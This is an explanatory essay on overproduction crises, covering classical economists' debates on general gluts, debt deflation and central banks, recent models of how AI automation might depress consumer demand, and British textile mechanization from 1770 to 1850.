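# What past overproduction crises suggest about an economic shock from AI abundance

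## What an overproduction crisis is, and how one could happen

An overproduction crisis is a period in which producers make more than they can sell at a price that covers their costs. Prices fall, unsold goods pile up, firms and farms fail, and people lose their work, although the economy can produce as much as before. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about what causes such crises and whether a whole economy can suffer one. If artificial intelligence (AI) makes a wide range of goods and services much cheaper to produce, output could exceed what people are able or willing to buy. That could lead to a collapse in demand, falling prices or political upheaval. Past periods of cheap, abundant production offer some evidence of how likely this is.

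A glut occurs when producers make more of a product than they can sell at a price that covers its cost. Gluts in single industries are common. Wheat farmers may be unable to sell their crop while shoemakers are short of workers, so a ruined farmer can look for work making shoes. In a general glut, most of the economy has unsold output and idle capacity at once, so a farmer who gives up wheat finds that shoemakers are laying people off too.

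### A glut in one industry

How much extra output hurts an industry depends mostly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. Demand for staple foods is usually inelastic, because people who already eat enough bread do not eat much more when it gets cheaper.

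Take an industry that sells 100 units at $1 each, and suppose new machines raise its output by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.25, each 1% off the price sells only a quarter of a percent more, so producers must cut the price by about 40% to sell the extra tenth. They then sell 110 units at 60 cents and take in $66, a third less than before. If the elasticity is 2, a price cut of about 5% is enough, and revenue rises to about $104.50. (The sums are rough, because they apply the elasticity to the starting price. If the elasticity stayed at 0.25 all the way down, the price would fall by 32% and revenue by a quarter.)

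Profit depends on costs as well as revenue. Producers whose machines have halved their costs may do well at 60 cents. Those who still produce the old way lose, as do those who borrowed to buy the machines expecting to sell at a dollar.

Thomas Malthus, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), described both cases without the modern term. Machinery had made British cotton goods much cheaper, and sales at home and abroad had grown so much that the industry's total output was worth more and it employed more people than before. He contrasted this with a product "of limited consumption", where manufacturers who had each spent £20,000 on labor could now meet the whole demand by spending £10,000 each. Half of their workers would have to find other work.

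When prices fall, producers often don't cut back, or do so only after a long time. The Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi, writing in the same years, gave several reasons. Workers would rather accept lower pay than leave the trade they live on. Mills and machines have no other use, so their owners keep running them for whatever they bring in. Owners also tend to blame last year's losses on bad luck. To Sismondi's reasons one can add that a single farmer is too small to move the price of wheat, so he gains nothing by growing less while his neighbors carry on.

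In the inelastic example, the industry loses $34 of revenue, and its customers keep $34 that they used to spend on its product. Much of the old dispute about general gluts is about whether customers spend such savings on other things. If they do, other industries can expand and hire the people who lost their jobs, but otherwise total spending falls.

### Whether there can be too much of everything

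Jean-Baptiste Say's *Of the Market for Products* (1819) gave the best-known argument that the money will come back, which economists later named Say's law. A tradesman sells his woollens for money only so that he can buy materials and food, and his customers can pay him only with money they earned by selling something themselves. Each product sold therefore creates a market for other products, up to its own value. A good harvest, for example, helps all the shopkeepers in the district. If woollens lie unsold, either the weavers have made too many or other people have produced too little to pay for them, and in the second case the remedy is for those people to produce more. Sismondi had pointed to the English manufactures flooding foreign markets. Say replied that Brazil could not absorb them because it produced too little to offer in return, and because English duties kept out much of what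 it did produce.

David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), applied Say's reasoning to saving. If a man with £100,000 a year were given another £10,000, he wrote, he would not lock it in a chest. He would spend it, use it in a business or lend it to somebody who would, and each of these would add to demand. Ricardo thought that people could eat only so much corn, but that they would always want more wine, better furniture and larger houses.

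Say's argument is hard to fault over long periods. He observed that the France of his day bought and sold five or six times as many goods as it had under Charles VI, some four centuries earlier, and French people could not have done that without producing them. If higher productivity left a permanent surplus that nobody could buy, economies could not have grown as they have. The argument is weaker over short periods. Say knew that some people bury their money, but he argued that someone, such as an heir, would eventually spend it. He may be right, but a manufacturer with wages to pay this week cannot wait that long. A later article, *Jean-Baptiste Say and the Law of Markets*, presents him as less dogmatic than his reputation suggests, because the economy he described was full of licences, taxes and embargoes, which can delay adjustment for a long time.

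Malthus thought the doctrine was wrong even in principle. He argued that if landlords and capitalists decide to live frugally, dismiss their servants and put the savings into production, the former servants will make more goods for sale while the people with money to spend consume less. Prices will then fall until production is no longer profitable. He thought Say and Ricardo had missed this because they compared goods only with one another. If corn and cloth both double in quantity, they still exchange at the old rate, but both may sell for less than they cost to make. Ricardo had admitted that there could be a "universal glut" of necessaries if everybody gave up luxuries and cared only about accumulating, though he thought this would be temporary and was hard to imagine in England. Malthus replied that this admission destroyed the principle.

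He was right that firms invest in order to sell, so investment cannot grow indefinitely while consumption shrinks. But in his example, savers still spend their savings on the new workers' wages. Profits fall, and he conceded that low profits would then discourage further saving. Lower profits hurt capitalists, but they don't by themselves explain why workers and factories throughout the economy should stand idle. His other main objection was that people might prefer leisure to more ribbons and velvets. This is less of a problem than he suggested, since someone who chooses to work less also produces less. It does harm when one person's choice puts others out of work, as when a farmer who has all the comforts he wants lays off his laborers.

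Malthus expected machinery itself to do little permanent harm, because cheaper goods tend to open new markets. He made an exception for cases where foreign markets stayed closed and people responded to the cheaper goods by saving more instead of spending more.

Sismondi thought the problem was who received the income. In his view, a manufacturer worth a million, with a thousand workers on bare subsistence, was a worse customer for industry than a hundred smaller manufacturers who each employed ten better-paid workers, because a very rich man buys a few fine things, often from far away, rather than a thousand cheap shirts. Sismondi wrote of England, in a passage that Rosa Luxemburg later quoted, "I have seen production increasing, whilst enjoyments were diminishing". Malthus agreed that thirty or forty proprietors with moderate incomes would make a better market than one with £100,000 a year.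 Ricardo's example of the rich man with an extra £10,000 partly answers both of them, because his purchases are still demand even though he buys different things. Unequal incomes lower total spending only if the rich spend a smaller share of each extra unit of income (a lower propensity to consume) and nobody borrows and spends what they save.

Karl Marx shifted attention from consumers to investors. Capitalists buy machines and materials only while they expect a profit. Investment is a large part of demand, so when profits fall, investment falls, and goods go unsold even though plenty of people need them. Marx believed that profitability tended to decline as capital accumulated, and that each crisis restored it, which made the next boom possible. His account of investment holds up well, since investment swings much more than consumption. The long-run decline in profitability is more doubtful,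 because technical progress makes machines cheaper as well as the goods they produce, and cheaper machines raise the return on capital.

John Stuart Mill cleared up most of the logical confusion in *Of the Influence of Consumption on Production*, an essay written in 1829 or 1830 and published in 1844 in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. He argued that Say's reasoning is correct for barter, where nobody can sell without buying in the same act. With money, a person can sell today and buy a year from now, and if most people want to do that at the same time, goods of every kind will go unsold. There is then too much of everything relative to money, because people would rather hold money than goods. Mill blamed "a want of commercial confidence" rather than excessive production, and he was sure that the condition could not last, since those who had sold without buying would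 eventually buy.

This shows that a general glut is possible even if production creates income, but it does not explain what happens while the glut lasts. If sales stop for a year, firms dismiss workers, and those workers cannot start buying again just because confidence has returned.

John Maynard Keynes supplied that account in 1936. In his theory, an economy's output depends on aggregate demand, which is total spending on goods and services by households, firms, government and foreigners. Its capacity only sets the upper limit. For example, an economy with no government or foreign trade might be able to produce 100. Households spend 80% of their income, and firms invest 20. At full output, total spending is 80 + 20 = 100, and everybody has work. If firms become pessimistic and invest only 15, sales fall. Firms then cut output, which lowers incomes, so households spend less and sales fall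 further. The decline stops at an income of 75, where households spend 60 and firms invest 15. A drop of 5 in investment has left a quarter of the economy's capacity idle, and no firm has a reason to expand, because each can already meet the existing demand for its goods.

Say's followers would reply that the interest rate should fall until firms want to borrow whatever households want to save. Keynes answered that it may not fall fast enough or far enough, since rates cannot go much below zero. His theory is strongest over a few years. It explains little about why an economy's capacity grows over decades, which Say's theory handles better. The sum above also assumes that prices don't change and that the authorities do nothing. Keynes's theory implies that cheaper production leads to a general glut only if something stops spending from keeping up.

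### Two kinds of falling prices

Deflation is a sustained fall in the general level of prices. It can happen in two ways. The first is supply-driven deflation, often called good deflation, in which better production methods lower prices. Total spending equals the average price times the quantity sold, so if these methods raise output by 3% while spending stays the same, prices must fall by about 3%. Costs fall along with prices, and a given wage buys more.

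Demand-driven deflation, the bad kind, starts with a fall in spending. Suppose spending drops by 10%. Firms cannot quickly reduce wages, rents and loan payments, so they lower their prices by perhaps 4% and produce about 6% less, and people lose their jobs. Telling the two kinds of deflation apart requires data on output and employment as well as prices, and both may occur in the same year.

Even the good kind of deflation can hurt people who owe money. Debts are fixed in money, so when prices fall, debtors have to give up more goods or labor to pay them. Suppose somebody owes $900 when a basket of ordinary goods costs $1. The debt is worth 900 baskets. If prices fall by 25%, the same $900 debt is worth 900 ÷ 0.75 = 1,200 baskets, a third more than before.

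Irving Fisher's *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) uses this effect to explain slumps. A slump begins when there is too much debt and something causes alarm. Borrowers sell goods and assets in a hurry to pay off their loans. As they repay the banks, deposits shrink, and deposits are most of what people use as money, so prices fall. Firms' assets and revenues shrink while their debts do not, and some go bankrupt. The rest make losses and cut output and jobs. People grow pessimistic and hoard cash, which slows spending further. Interest rates may look low throughout, but a loan at 2% costs the borrower about 7% in goods if prices are falling by 5% a year.

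Debt deflation feeds on itself when prices fall by a larger percentage than debts do. Fisher wrote that "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe." For example, if debtors pay off 20% of what they owe while prices fall by 25%, the remaining debt is 0.80 ÷ 0.75, or about 107% of the original in real terms.

Extra debt burdens can reduce total spending even though every dollar a debtor loses is a gain to some creditor. People usually borrow because they want to spend, and they cut back by more than their creditors add. Bankruptcies also cause banks to fail, which hurts sound borrowers. Fisher called the theory tentative and said he was stating it without proof. The later article *Insights on deflation theory* argues that prominent attempts to formalize it, in models where prices move to balance every market, failed to produce a lasting depression, and that Keynes's approach does better.

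Fisher could find no great depression in which overproduction had been a chief cause, though he accepted that an economy could in theory produce too much of everything. He suspected that people mistook a shortage of money for an excess of goods. In his view, deflation and heavy debt did much more harm together than either did alone. He thought new technology could contribute indirectly. Inventions offer unusually high profits, people borrow to get a share of them, and their debts make a later fall in prices dangerous.

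### Why central banks matter

Cheaper production in one sector does not have to lower the general price level. If a fifth of all spending goes on products whose prices fall by 10%, that takes 2 percentage points off the average price change. A 5% rise in all other prices adds 4 points, so prices still rise by 2% on average. A central bank, the public institution that controls a country's money and its short-term interest rates, can aim for such a result by cutting interest rates when overall inflation is too low. Borrowing and spending then increase, and the money that buyers save on the cheaper products helps raise demand for the others.

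In the older episodes, governments that tied their currencies to gold had much less freedom to do this. Fisher was confident that governments could control the price level, and cited Sweden, which had kept its own within 2% of a chosen target for almost two years. Modern central banks have trouble once interest rates are close to zero, and government spending or tax cuts may then be needed as well. A stable price level also doesn't protect a particular group of producers. In the example, prices in the one sector still fall, and if demand for its products is inelastic, its revenue shrinks even if the central bank keeps the overall price level stable. Fisher acknowledged that a stable dollar would still leave a country exposed to excessive debt, overproduction and unemployment caused by technology.

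### Five questions for each episode

Six episodes, from the textile machines of the 1770s to Chinese industry since 2022, allow some of this to be checked against events. The same five questions apply to all of them:

1. What happened to prices, both of the products concerned and in general?
2. What happened to total spending in the economy?
3. What became of the people whose work or income the change took away?
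4. What happened in politics?
5. What did governments try, and did it help?

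## Why some economists fear AI could shrink consumer demand

Much of the 2026 debate about AI and demand began with CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo to investors published in February 2026 but dated June 2028. In it, AI has kept improving for two years, yet US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% since October 2026. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo reportedly got more than twenty million views on X and may have contributed to a later fall in software stocks. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a rebuttal.

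In the scenario, companies lay off office workers because AI does their work for less. The workers then spend less, so the businesses that sold to them lose revenue and cut costs by buying more AI. CitriniResearch wrote that this spiral had "no natural brake". One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. Debt makes things worse, as software firms default on their loans and homeowners with excellent credit records struggle with mortgages they took out when they earned more.

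In the memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary consumer spending by 3% to 4%, and white-collar workers do about 75% of that spending. If the 2% who lose their jobs are typical of the group and stop all discretionary spending, the direct loss is only 1.5%. The rest has to come from people who still have jobs but spend less because they fear losing them. This is plausible and resembles Mill's "want of commercial confidence", but it is less certain than the direct effect.

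Others can still spend the money that firms save on workers. The memo describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the suppliers, shareholders and customers spend less of this $30 million than the workers would have. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, similarly argued that when insurers and travel agencies lose revenue to AI, their customers keep that money and can spend it on other things. It saw more danger in a few technology companies earning very large profits and saving them.

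CitriniResearch used the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy. Citadel Securities objected that this breaks the rules of accounting. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, equals the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, so it cannot keep rising while total spending collapses. This is correct, and it means the scenario's boom years require investment in things like data centers to grow by more than consumption falls. But output and spending can still fall together, as they do later in the memo, when the economy enters a recession in 2027.

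### Why firms might automate too much

Firms might keep laying off workers even if they foresee that layoffs will destroy the market they sell to. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the industry, so most of the damage falls on its rivals.

Their model has *N* identical firms. A task costs *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating the task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easy tasks first, and each further task is harder to hand over. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs an extra *k*α to integrate, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Each replaced worker reduces the industry's sales by

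ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Here η is the fraction of the lost wage that the worker gets back through a new job or benefits, and λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's products. If the wage is $1, η is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, a replaced worker loses 70 cents of income and spends 35 cents less on those products.

The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that replaces the worker loses only ℓ/*N*. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task just covers this loss and the cost of integration:

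*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α = 0, which gives α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms could agree on one rate for everybody, they would count the whole loss ℓ and choose α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The difference between the two rates is the amount of excess automation:

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

It is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of competitors.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with AI that costs 30% of the wage, the values of η and λ above, and a very large number of firms. The saving *s* is then 70 cents and ℓ/*N* is close to zero, so each firm automates 0.70/*k* of its tasks. The rate that would be best for the firms jointly is (0.70 − 0.35)/*k* = 0.35/*k*. With *k* equal to $1, the two rates are 70% and 35%. At 35%, each firm earns about 6 cents per task more than it would without AI. At 70%, the savings net of integration costs and the lost sales are both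 24.5 cents per task, so the firms gain nothing. Their workers' total income falls by 49%, compared with 24.5% at the lower rate.

Automation can even leave profits lower than before. Suppose integration is free and AI costs 70 cents per task, so that each replacement saves 30 cents but eliminates 35 cents of sales. Every firm replaces all its workers and ends up 5 cents per task worse off. A firm that kept its workers would still lose sales as the others automated, but would miss the savings. Because each firm does better by automating whatever the others do, firms have little reason to keep a promise of restraint unless somebody can enforce it.

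The result depends heavily on η. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, η is above 1 and ℓ is negative. Firms then automate too little, because each ignores the extra customers it creates for the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, since workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

The argument that competing firms ignore the harm they do to one another's sales is convincing, but it is less clear that this would cause a slump in the whole economy. The model covers one industry, and in the basic version the owners buy none of its products. If they spend their profits on holidays or new offices, other industries gain, but the model leaves out that spending. In an extension where owners do buy the industry's products, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear. The basic model also keeps output fixed and lets the price fall until customers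 buy everything, so no factory stands idle. It does not count customers' gain from lower prices as a benefit.

### When income moves to people who spend less

Alex Imas considers the economy as a whole in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starting with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. If machines take over the fishing, the workers can all pick coconuts, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. If machines take over the coconut picking too, the workers earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so machines that could produce 10,000 sit mostly idle.

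In his numerical example, workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners 20%. At first workers receive 60% of national income, so the average propensity to consume is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. People also buy a baseline amount of 38 whatever their income. Output equals total spending:

output = 38 + 0.62 × output, which gives output = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

Then AI reduces the workers' share to 5% and prices fall by 30%. The average propensity to consume falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output is now 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52. This is barely half of what the economy produced before, even though it could now produce far more.

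Baseline consumption would have to double, to 76.5, to keep output at 100. Imas instead assumes that people are close to satiated, meaning they don't want much more of anything even when it is cheap. He also assumes that nobody invests the owners' savings and that interest rates do not respond.

Imas's result depends most on his assumption that money people save is lost to the economy. With baseline consumption at 40, output in his example drops below 100 as soon as the labor share is under 57%, which doesn't support his claim that the labor share would have to fall a very long way before output shrank. In the most extreme 2030 scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, the labor share is 45% and the economy grows by 15%. Imas's formula gives an output of about 82 for the same labor share. The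 two results differ because of his assumption about savings.

The fall in the US labor share is a rough test of this fear. CitriniResearch puts the share at 64% in 1974 and 56% in 2024. Imas's propensities to consume imply that a fall of that size would reduce output by about 14% if nothing else changed. The economy grew enormously over those fifty years instead of collapsing, so other spending must have made up the difference. Households may have borrowed to fund some of that spending, but their borrowing cannot grow faster than income forever.

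Imas then adds investment to the model. The economy again starts with an output of 100, of which firms invest 15. After the labor share collapses, investment would have to take up more than half of output to absorb everything owners want to save. Imas assumes that interest rates can't fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile. Output then settles at about 37, lower than in the version without investment, because firms that expect fewer customers also buy fewer machines. This figure follows if baseline consumption stays at 23 (what remains of the original 100 after 62 of other consumption and 15 of investment) and firms keep investing 15% of output: 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37.

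This version better answers the objection that savings become investment, but it relies on a floor under interest rates. While rates are well above zero, a central bank can cut them to support demand. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) also finds that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, and that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom.

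Imas answers the question in his title with "Probably not." He expects a gradual transition in which people keep many jobs that depend on physical presence or trust, and in which governments act before output falls by half. He also doubts that the rich will run out of things to buy, since earlier generations did not imagine air conditioning or video games, and life extension might be next. By September 2026 he was more worried about exaggerated hopes than about shrinkage. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest growth of 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

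Citadel Securities made the same point about human wants. It noted that Keynes predicted in 1930 that higher productivity would let people work only fifteen hours a week, but they mostly chose to consume more. This is good evidence against satiation in general, but those people had wages to spend. In Imas's example, the people with unmet wants have no money, so demand depends on whether the owners keep finding new things to buy or invest in, as Ricardo believed a rich man with an extra £10,000 would.

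The rebuttal also lists what a lasting fall in demand would require: much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of labor, no government response through taxes or spending, very little new investment, and no limit on the supply of computing power. A permanent slump may require all of these, but an ordinary recession requires much less. In the Keynesian example above, a fall in investment of 5% of output was enough to leave a quarter of the economy's capacity idle.

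Imas also describes an older model, "Robots Are Us" by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation shrinks the economy because people save too little. Young people either write software or provide services that machines cannot, and the wages they save for old age pay for the economy's machines and buildings. When software starts to last longer, programmers at first earn more. Later, existing code meets most of employers' needs, so programmers move into services and push down wages there as well. The young then save less, and the economy gradually loses capital.

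In one simulation, people save little and the fraction of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline would unfold over decades.

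This isn't a glut, since nothing goes unsold. The two models differ in what the owners of capital do with their income. In Imas's example they are rich people who save most of it, and in "Robots Are Us" they are retired people who spend it. Both kinds of owner exist, so some of the excess saving by the rich could make up for the shortage of saving by the retired.

### Whether weak sales slow automation or speed it up

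Citadel Securities disputed the claim that nothing would slow the spiral. It noted that survey data in early 2026 showed little change in how many people used AI at work every day, and that new technologies have usually taken a long time to spread through firms. It also argued that firms trying to automate quickly would bid up the price of computing power until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. Both are reasons to expect a slower spiral, which would give workers and governments more time, but the computing shortage would ease as suppliers built more capacity.

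*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a different limit on automation. The BIS had explained the mechanism in its annual report a few months earlier. As AI advances, income moves from workers, who spend it on goods and services, into further investment in AI. This investment keeps total spending up for a while. But firms invest because they hope to sell something, and they can see that their future market is shrinking. At some point, automating another task is no longer profitable, so they stop automating.

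The BIS compared four scenarios. In the first, AI changes little and output keeps growing by 2% a year. In the second, a limited boost permanently raises growth by a fixed amount. In the third, AI improves itself, growth explodes and the labor share falls toward zero. In the fourth, demand becomes the bottleneck. Growth rises at first and later drops below its old trend, while the labor share falls less than in the third. In that scenario, the natural rate of interest, at which spending matches what the economy can produce, rises and then falls below its starting point. Inflation would tend to follow the same path.

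Even the bottleneck scenario is much milder than the one in the CitriniResearch memo. The bottleneck leads to slow growth because weak demand stops automation before firms have replaced all their workers. The outcome depends on things nobody can yet measure well, including how much AI profits rely on consumers and how quickly AI products become obsolete. An AI company that sells mainly to other AI companies could keep investing for longer, although those companies presumably need outside customers eventually.

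*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) assumes instead that firms automate faster when weak sales squeeze their profits. Chen calls the paper a stress test rather than a forecast. In the model, the outcome depends on how fast AI takes over tasks compared with how fast the economy creates new ones for people. If new tasks appear fast enough, labor's share of income holds up or rises. If they appear somewhat too slowly, it settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the cycle of weak sales and faster automation drives labor's share to zero unless the government intervenes.

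The explosive case has two problems. Firms in the model feel pressure only when sales fall below their expectations, so the feedback disappears if they correctly foresee the decline. The proof in the main text also seems to contain a mistake. Chen concludes that the economy is stable if AI does not displace workers too quickly, but the formula in the proof implies that faster displacement makes it more stable. The general idea of a race is sensible, but the exact threshold deserves little weight.

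Chen's data are also weak evidence for a spiral. The velocity of money, the number of times a dollar is spent in a year, fell in the US from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. Chen sees this as consistent with income moving to people who spend less, but velocity also falls when a central bank creates a lot of money, as the Federal Reserve did after 2008 and in 2020. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but they had also done so between 2015 and 2019, and the change between the two periods was too small to rule out chance.

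Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives a better reason why weak sales might encourage automation. A law office has to pay its staff whether or not clients come, but it pays for AI only when it uses it. With a full team, the office does better work, charges more for it, and spends a smaller share of its revenue on AI. The team is therefore worth its payroll only when business is good. Business depends partly on whether other local firms have kept their staff, because those workers are also customers.

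Suppose every firm in a town has a payroll of $100,000. With a full team, a firm keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. It can replace half the team, which saves $50,000 in wages, but then it keeps only 40 cents. Workers spend 60% of their wages locally, and all profits and AI fees leave town. If all the firms keep their teams, each has sales of $260,000. If all of them automate, local wages fall by $50,000 per firm and sales fall by $30,000, to $230,000. One firm's profit then depends on what the others do:

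| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $56,000 | $38,000 |
| This firm automates | $54,000 | $42,000 |

Each firm earns more by keeping its team if the others keep theirs, and by automating if the others automate. All the firms are better off if they all keep their teams, but a single firm that rebuilt its team in an automated town would lose $4,000. Banerjee and Wang show that when firms reorganize at different times, expectations can decide the outcome, so the same town can recover or decline depending on which its firms expect.

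This differs from the layoff trap, where automating is profitable whatever other firms do. Here firms would keep their teams if they were confident that the others would too, so a temporary policy might be enough. With the numbers above, however, both outcomes are possible only if AI can replace between about 46% and 52% of each team. Below that range firms keep their teams anyway, and above it they all automate. Flexible wages narrow the range, because lower pay makes it cheaper to rebuild a team.

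The model also describes a region that buys its AI from elsewhere. Local ownership of the firms doesn't remove the trap, because the AI fees still leave the region. In the world economy as a whole, those fees remain as income for AI companies, their employees, and the people who build their data centers. The argument therefore applies better to a city or country that imports AI than to the global economy, and a country that exports AI might gain the spending that others lose.

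### Cheaper goods and fixed debts

Lower prices help the people whose wages fall. If AI cuts someone's pay by 10% and prices by 15%, that person can buy about 6% more than before. Chen accepts that this could offset much of the damage, but gives three reasons it might not. Firms with little competition may keep the savings as profit. People spend a lot on housing, health care and education, where AI may not reduce costs much. And mortgage payments stay the same when prices fall.

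Lost income could make borrowers much more likely to default. In Chen's model, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2.1% chance of defaulting within a year. A permanent 20% loss of income, which leaves income at only 1.2 times the payments, raises that chance to about 18%, and a 30% loss raises it to about 40%. These figures come from an assumed formula rather than records of actual borrowers, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact percentages.

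High earners matter because they do much of the spending as well as the borrowing. Chen estimates that the top fifth of US earners account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending. If their incomes fell by 10% and they cut spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by 4.7% to 6.5%. They could cut less by drawing on savings, at least for a while.

Chen notes that income losses would cause a financial crisis only if they were permanent, hit many borrowers at the same time, and came when lenders were unable or unwilling to change the terms of their loans. When the car industry declined in Detroit in the 2000s, house prices there fell by 40%, but a local collapse need not spread to the rest of the country. AI could be more dangerous because the same software can replace office workers in many cities at once.

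## Textile and threshing machines in Britain, 1770–1850

Malthus used British cotton as his example of an industry that machinery had enlarged. Cotton output grew enormously between 1770 and 1850, and most of it was sold. But hand spinners and then handloom weavers lost their livelihoods, and in 1830 farm laborers rioted against threshing machines, which were replacing their winter work.

### Cheap yarn and the boom in hand weaving

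Spinners twist raw cotton into yarn, and weavers cross the yarn on a loom to make cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that Samuel Crompton's spinning mule reduced this to 2,000 hours in about 1780, and that power-assisted mules reduced it to 300 by about 1795.

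Hand spinning was one of Britain's most common jobs. Schneider (2024), in *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution*, estimates that it employed up to 8% of the population in about 1770. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the protests soon faded, and many economists of the time concluded that the growing cotton trade had absorbed everyone who lost work. Many former spinners did take up weaving.

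Work for women was scarce in many other places. Schneider's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* describes a survey from the early 1830s in which 34% of 1,563 parishes had little or irregular work for women and 14% had none. Women may have lost work for other reasons too, but a number of parishes mentioned spinning even though the survey didn't ask about it. In *Stranded spinsters*, Schneider suggests that historians overlooked hand spinners partly because nearly all were women and children working at home.

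Once yarn was cheap, merchants needed many more weavers to turn it into cloth. Britain had about 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and nearly a quarter of a million at the peak, around 1810 to 1820. Robert Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016) reports that a Manchester weaver earned about as much as a building laborer in 1768, and that weavers' earnings surged in the late 1790s, reaching two or three times a laborer's wage in the best years.

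### How high pay helped the power loom

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, started work on a power loom in 1784. He spent about £30,000 on it and never made a profit from it. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. His loom averaged about 35 passes of the thread across the cloth per minute, including stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed 65.

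Mills could make money with such a slow loom because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. They also used a new machine that coated the yarn with flour paste before weaving, which allowed one woman with an assistant to run two looms.

Allen argues that the slow loom was profitable only because hand weavers had become so expensive. A standard 29-yard piece of cotton cloth sold for an average of 279 pence between 1800 and 1814 (a pound was 240 pence). He calculates that the price would have been 249 pence if weavers had earned only a laborer's wage. A good weaver made about two pieces a week, so the boom added roughly 60 pence to his weekly earnings. By Allen's figures, a mill owner could earn a 15% return at 279 pence with looms that ran at 38 passes a minute. At 249 pence, the looms would have needed 64 passes a minute just to be worth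 installing, a speed they did not reach until around 1820.

The linen industry in Ulster supports the argument that low wages slow the adoption of machines. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but wages in Ireland were low, and manufacturers there still used hand weavers in the 1840s. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose and power looms spread.

Allen concludes that the power loom might never have been invented without the weavers' high pay. This goes further than his evidence. Cartwright had spent his fortune on the loom before the surge of the late 1790s, so inventors were interested in the problem anyway. The calculation is better evidence that high pay brought the loom into use years earlier than it would have been otherwise. Once mills were using it, mechanics kept improving it, and its speed rose to about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

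### Why the extra cloth found buyers

British imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Foreign customers bought much of the cloth, and cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% in the mid-1810s. Trade slumps were frequent, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that output and employment grew in a wide range of industries and that Britain had no mass unemployment. The machines therefore did not cause a lasting general glut.

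*AI and Jobs* (Bessen 2018) reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Making 100 times as much cloth with 30 times the output per hour takes about 3.3 times as much labor.

Bessen derives a simple rule for when this happens. If each worker makes *A* yards of cloth and customers buy *D*(*p*) yards at price *p*, the industry needs

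*L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*

workers. Suppose that wages are the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to cost. When *A* rises by 1%, the price falls by 1% and customers buy ε% more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each yard also needs 1% less labor. For small changes,

percentage change in *L* = ε − 1

so employment grows only if the elasticity is above 1. For example, suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as much cloth and the industry needs twice as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 1.4 times as much, and nearly 30% of the jobs disappear.

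In practice, the price of cloth also covers raw cotton and machines. If labor is only half the cost, a 1% gain in labor productivity lowers the price by 0.5%, and the price elasticity of demand must be above 2 for employment to grow. Bessen estimates that this elasticity was 2.13 for American cotton in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995.

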